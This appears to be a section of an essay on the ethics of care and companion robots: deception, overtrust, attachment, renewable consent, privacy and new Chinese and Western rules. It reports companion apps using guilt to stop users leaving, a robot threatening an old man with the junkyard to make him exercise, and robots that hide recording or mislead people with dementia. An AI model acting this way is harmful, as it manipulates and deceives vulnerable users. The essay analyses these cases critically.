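### Effects on people's own conduct

The cash-box experiment raised the possibility that robots change what people themselves find acceptable. *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (2026), from the University of Turku in Finland, reports a related effect on honesty. Participants in its studies imagined that a grocery shop cashier had charged them too little. The cashier was either a human or a robot, and either quick or slow to learn from errors that customers reported. Participants were more dishonest when a robot cashier learned slowly, but a human cashier's speed of learning made no difference.

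Perhaps people feel they owe a human cashier honesty in any case, but report a robot's error only if it does some good, even though the shop loses the same amount of money either way. There is little point in reporting an error to a cashier who will repeat it, but that applies equally to the slow human, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference. These purchases were imagined, however, and people at a real till may behave better or worse than they predict.

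There is less evidence that robots can improve people's conduct. The robot that urged people not to cheat had little effect, and the refusal in the cash-box video may only have avoided the damage that a careless question would have done. The video's viewers also saw only one exchange, between a robot and a stranger. A care robot would talk to the same person every day for years, and its influence might grow, or fade as the person stopped listening to its stock phrases.

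## Deception, dependence, consent and privacy

A care robot has many chances to mislead the person it looks after. That person may come to rely on it too much, and the robot will touch and record them. In 2014 the roboticist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard proposed a code of ethics for people who work in human-robot interaction that addresses these concerns. The code is based on respect for persons, which Riek and Howard expect robots themselves to show as far as their sensors and software allow. Under the code, designers should respect people's emotional needs, frailty and privacy. They should also make informed consent possible, provide obvious ways to opt out, and bear in mind that people grow attached to robots.

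Several of these principles, including those on privacy and consent, apply only as far as reasonable design objectives allow, so a company that aims to build a companion people will love could comply with very little effort.

### False statements, hidden abilities and displayed feelings

In a 2020 article, the philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception: making false statements about the world, displaying feelings the robot lacks, and concealing abilities it has.

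A rule against false statements can limit a robot to asserting what its records support, with software checking each sentence against them before the robot speaks. This rule still allows true statements that mislead. If a woman asks whether the robot is watching her, it can truthfully answer that its camera is off while its microphone records her. The rule also works badly for a woman with dementia who asks every evening when her husband will be home, although he died years ago. If the robot tells her the truth, she may hear the news each time as if for the first time. The robot could instead say "Tell me about him," which asserts nothing false but leaves her believing that he is alive.

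A rule for hidden abilities could require the robot to show a signal whenever a sensor is recording. Engineers can wire an indicator light into the camera's power supply so that the camera cannot run without it, which is more reliable than controlling the light with software. But a visitor who sees the light learns only that the camera is on, not whether the robot is identifying her face or estimating her mood. The robot's shape can also mislead her, because a robot with cameras in its chest can turn its head away while she undresses and still record her.

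In 2024, Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people about a case of each type of deception. People objected most to a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a visitor, less to a shop robot that pretended to feel pain while moving furniture, and least to a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home. Because the study used only one story for each type, it is hard to tell whether people were judging the type of deception or the motive, since the lie about the husband was meant kindly and the filming was not.

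### Whether pretended feeling wrongs anyone

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets in 2002, and in 2006 he and Linda Sparrow extended the objection to robots that care for old people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Part of what people value in affection is that somebody really feels it.
2. A robot feels nothing.
3. So anyone who gets that value from a robot is mistaken about the robot.
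4. Designers who encourage the mistake wrong her, especially if age or illness stops her from correcting it.

Most critics dispute the third step. People cry at films without believing that anyone has died, and someone might enjoy a robot's greeting in the same way. Danaher goes further and argues that a robot which consistently behaves as if it had a feeling is not deceiving anyone, because behaviour is also our evidence for what other people feel. This seems less convincing, because we also know that other people are built much as we are, whereas a company designed the robot's greeting to sell the robot.

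There is some evidence that pretence helps. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a ten-week trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents had sessions with PARO, a robotic seal that moves and responds to touch, some had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had usual care. PARO improved residents' pleasure compared with usual care. It did better than the switched-off seal only at holding their attention and getting them to talk. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a soft toy and a regular visit rather than from simulated feeling.

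The trial measured the residents' mood and engagement, not what they believed. The comparison with films works only while a person knows that the feeling is pretended. A woman who understands this on Monday may be saving her lunch for the robot seal by Thursday. In that case, what she gives up because of her mistake, such as food, matters more than the mistake itself.

A more workable rule would let a robot show warmth but forbid it to display feelings in order to change what someone does. It could greet its user cheerfully, but it could not tell her that it would be lonely if she went out. The rule would also stop the robot that told an old man it would be sent to the junkyard unless he exercised. And it would stop a robot from looking sad to get a child to take her asthma inhaler, even if nothing else worked. Some parents would reasonably want an exception for that case.

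### Following a robot that has just been lost

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested for it in 2016 with a fake fire. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It took 13 of them straight there, but with the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled. Once the participant was inside the meeting room with the door shut, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant came out to find the robot pointing to a doorway at the back that they had never used. They could also leave through the marked exit they had come in by.

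All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small group, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. If only four in five people would follow such a robot, all 13 would do so about one time in 18.

Robinette and colleagues then tested worse-performing robots on smaller groups. For five participants, the robot broke down on the way to the room, and the experimenter told them it was broken. All five still followed it in the emergency. For six others, the robot pointed into a dark room whose doorway was partly blocked by furniture. Two of them went in, two stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

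People in a university experiment may well assume that the smoke is harmless and that the robot is there for a reason. The main experiment also compared two robots, not a robot with an exit sign pointing the same way, so some participants may simply have been following directions. The study is more useful as evidence about an obvious remedy, making robots announce their faults. A person told the five participants with the broken robot about its fault, and it made no difference.

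Under a stricter rule, a guide robot that failed a check would stop pointing altogether. This rule would be wrong in a fire if the usual exit were blocked and the faulty robot still had the right map.

Trust also depends on what a robot seems to be for. In 2017 Serena Booth and colleagues had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student residence at Harvard. Three of the 16 people who were on their own let it in. When the researchers disguised it as a food delivery robot, 16 of 21 did.

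### Attachment and leaving

Much of the recent evidence on emotional dependence comes from chatbots. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who chose to use a chatbot more also reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. The researchers had assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. In the same year, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps and found that over a third of the replies to a user's goodbye contained an emotional tactic, such as guilt, to keep the user talking. A humanoid robot running similar software could also use physical contact, such as taking hold of the user's hand.

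Such robots are already on sale. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer UBTech had more than 13,361 pre-orders for its lifelike U1 series by early July, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. The company markets them for "emotional companionship" and states that they are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners, but a buyer's attachment will depend on how the robot behaves at home.

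Guidelines issued by China's science ministry on 30 November 2026 include a rule against training robots to lengthen use or deepen attachment. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (Wen, 2026) reports that the ministry also wants developers of companion robots to assess how hard it is for a user to leave, and to provide a way to end both the interaction and the relationship. An inspector can check the training objective for forbidden targets, but a company that trains its robot to increase subscription renewals may produce the same attachment without naming it as a goal.

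The relationship may also end because the robot stops working. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing, and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, might stop working because it depended on the company's servers. The children who used it needed a robot that could keep working without the company, or at least enough notice for their parents to prepare them, and a button for ending the relationship would have provided neither.

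### Consent that has to be renewed

People consent to something only if they know what it is, understand it and are free to refuse. For a robot, consent to an action *a* at time *t*, given earlier at time *t*₀, could count as valid when:

informed(*a*) ∧ understood(*a*) ∧ agreed(*a*, *t*₀) ∧ *t* − *t*₀ ≤ *T* ∧ no withdrawal since *t*₀

*T* is how long an agreement lasts, which might be months for medication reminders and a single occasion for help in the bath. The robot can check the time limit and record a "yes" and a later "no". Spoken assent, the proxy in the ALMI home robot's rule, covers only these parts. Understanding is harder to check. The robot could ask her to say in her own words what it is about to do, as doctors sometimes do with patients, but it would then have to judge her answer.

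Consent has to be renewable, partly because people change their minds and partly because the robot changes. A woman who agreed to a robot that reminds her to take her tablets has not agreed to a software update that lets it read her emotions. The Chinese guidelines require developers to repeat the risk assessment after a major upgrade or a change of use, according to Liu (2026) in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*. It would make sense to ask for the user's consent again then.

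A rule that requires fresh consent for every touch works badly in ordinary care. A robot that helps someone out of bed might touch her arm, back and legs. If it asks before each touch, after a week she will say yes without listening. If she stumbles, the robot has no time to ask. She could agree in advance to being caught, but designers would have to think of that case and explain it to her.

Dementia makes understanding and memory uncertain. English law assesses capacity separately for each decision, by whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Retaining it briefly can be enough. A woman may therefore validly agree at nine o'clock to help with dressing and to a camera, and by noon have forgotten about the camera while it is still running. One solution is for someone with legal authority to consent on her behalf, and for the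 robot to stop at any sign of refusal from her, such as pulling away. This prevents the robot from holding her against her will, but it also means the robot will stop halfway through cleaning her if she pushes it away, so a human carer has to be within reach.

The usual rule for children is that a parent consents and the child gets more say with age. This rule fails when the parent is a danger to the child. If a 12-year-old tells the robot that her father hits her, and he holds the account, giving him access to the recordings may put her at greater risk. Designers would need to decide beforehand who else the robot should tell, but a child who knew that it repeated what she said might not confide in it.

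### Recording people nobody asked

A robot's privacy rule has to allow some disclosure, because a care robot must be able to tell someone when a person falls. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a condition, such as confidentiality. Engineers can list the permitted combinations, so that the robot may, for example, tell the nurse about a fall but not the insurer.

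The list fails to protect privacy when permitted information reveals something else. Suppose a woman lets the robot send her son a daily summary of her movements so that he knows she is up and about. If the summaries show six trips to the bathroom every night, he may work out that she has a medical problem she meant to keep from him, even though the robot has sent only a permitted type of information to a permitted recipient.

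Visitors, neighbours and plumbers have not agreed to be observed by the robot. It cannot ask for their consent before sensing them, because it has to detect people to ask them and to avoid hitting them. Remembering a refusal is also difficult. To recognise a neighbour who objects to cameras, the robot would need to store her face or other identifying data, the kind of data collection she objects to. If it blurred everyone except the user, it would not notice that a visitor had collapsed. It could also process images without storing them, which would reduce the harm from leaks, but it would still be watching people.

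### China turns principles into requirements

Two Chinese ministries have recently addressed these duties, in documents with different legal force. Gu (2026) reports in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* that the science ministry's guidelines are for research institutions and researchers to consult. Under the guidelines, robots should carry an easily recognised mark identifying them as robots, and developers must not make them imitate humans so closely that people mistake them for humans. People must be able to pause, adjust or stop a robot and take over control. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) adds that developers of robots for children, old people and people with disabilities should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

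On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry proposed a stronger measure, a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The plan to write the standard is open for comment from 3 to 9 December, so the final wording does not yet exist. Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists what the ministry wants in it. A robot would have to indicate that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on. Users would get a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode, and would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. The standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and ban robots from inducing dependence. Manufacturers would also have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data on time and erase everything when a robot is scrapped.

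Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the standard is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids, and that three large manufacturers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft it. These companies know what is technically feasible, but UBTech also has orders for thousands of companion robots, so it has an interest in how narrowly the standard defines "excessive".

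News reports already differ on which physical contact requires consent. *China proposes new rules to regulate humanoid robot emotional bonds* (2026), in Ghana's The New Statesman, describes consent before any physical contact, whereas Zhou and Zhang describe it only for intimate contact. A robot bound by the broader version could not steady a woman who stumbled unless she had agreed beforehand. The New Statesman also mentions parental consent for users under 14, which Zhou and Zhang do not list.

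### What a machine can check

Engineers could program or test some of these requirements almost as written. Others contain a word that somebody has to interpret for each user.

| Requirement | What software or an inspector can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant self-identification | The signal is on whenever the robot is | Whether this user notices and understands it |
| One-touch control for emotional mode | One press stops the listed behaviours | Which behaviours count as emotional |
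| Advance consent to intimate contact | A confirmation came before the contact | What is intimate, and whether she understood |
| Human override | The robot stops within a set time | Whether the person can tell when to use it |
| No training for attachment | The stated training objective | Whether another objective has the same effect |
| No "excessive" companionship | Hours of use, time of day, number of goodbyes ignored | How much is too much for her |
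| Timely deletion of data | Logs, and tests on scrapped robots | How long the robot needs the data |

Self-identification is easy to test, but it deals only with mistaken beliefs. Gao Xuesong, a researcher quoted by Liu, argues that people can decide how to treat a robot only once they know it is one. That is true, but someone who knows she is talking to a machine can still become dependent on it. The form of the signal matters too. If a U1 spoke a reminder every ten minutes, its owner would hear about 18 over its battery life of roughly three hours, and would soon stop noticing them. A woman with dementia might need all of these reminders, or she might find them upsetting.

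The button that turns off emotional mode has a similar limit, because the most attached users are the least likely to press it. Designers also have to decide which behaviors it turns off. Jokes and declarations of affection are clear candidates, but a gentle tone of voice may be what makes a frightened patient accept help. If a relative presses the button, or the patient presses it by accident, the robot she talked to that morning will suddenly seem cold to her.

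Hours of use alone can't define "excessive". Suppose two women each talk to a robot for three hours a day. One is housebound and used to spend the time watching television, while the other has stopped seeing her sister. The robot's logs would look the same, but the women differ in what they would otherwise be doing. A robot might notice that the sister no longer visits, but only by monitoring the woman's social life, which makes the privacy problem worse. Reading her feelings directly is not an easy solution either, because the robot would make mistakes. UBTech claims that its robots recognise emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy. Even if a robot were 90 per cent accurate at home, it would get about 18 readings wrong in three hours if it took one a minute.

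Under a more practical rule, when her hours of use changed markedly, the robot could ask her about it or suggest that she discuss it with someone she has chosen in advance. Regulators have little research to guide them in setting that threshold. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less work on standards or social and ethical questions.

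Regulators can avoid the word "excessive" by setting an age limit. China did this earlier in 2026 when it banned minors from using virtual partners, according to Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026). A machine can apply that rule if it knows the user's age. The rule does not protect lonely adults, and the industry ministry would not want to ban companionship for them, since it acknowledges the benefits for older people.

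### Rules in other countries

The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, treats deception, over-reliance and loss of privacy as ethical hazards that designers should assess much as they assess physical hazards such as crushed fingers. It is guidance, so manufacturers can ignore it. New York has a binding law on AI companions, written mainly for chatbots, which requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. On a U1, whose battery lasts two to four hours, that would mean at most one reminder per charge after the opening notice. The Chinese proposal calls for a continuous signal instead.

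The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A metal robot on wheels probably falls under this exception, but the people most likely to mistake a robot for a person do not meet that standard. The act's preamble does ask providers of systems meant for vulnerable groups to take those groups' characteristics into account.

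The act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A companion robot in a care home reads residents' faces to decide how to respond, but its camera also captures nurses, whom the ban covers because they are at work. Its maker would have to show that the robot does not infer the nurses' emotions, so the robot must be able to tell nurses from residents.
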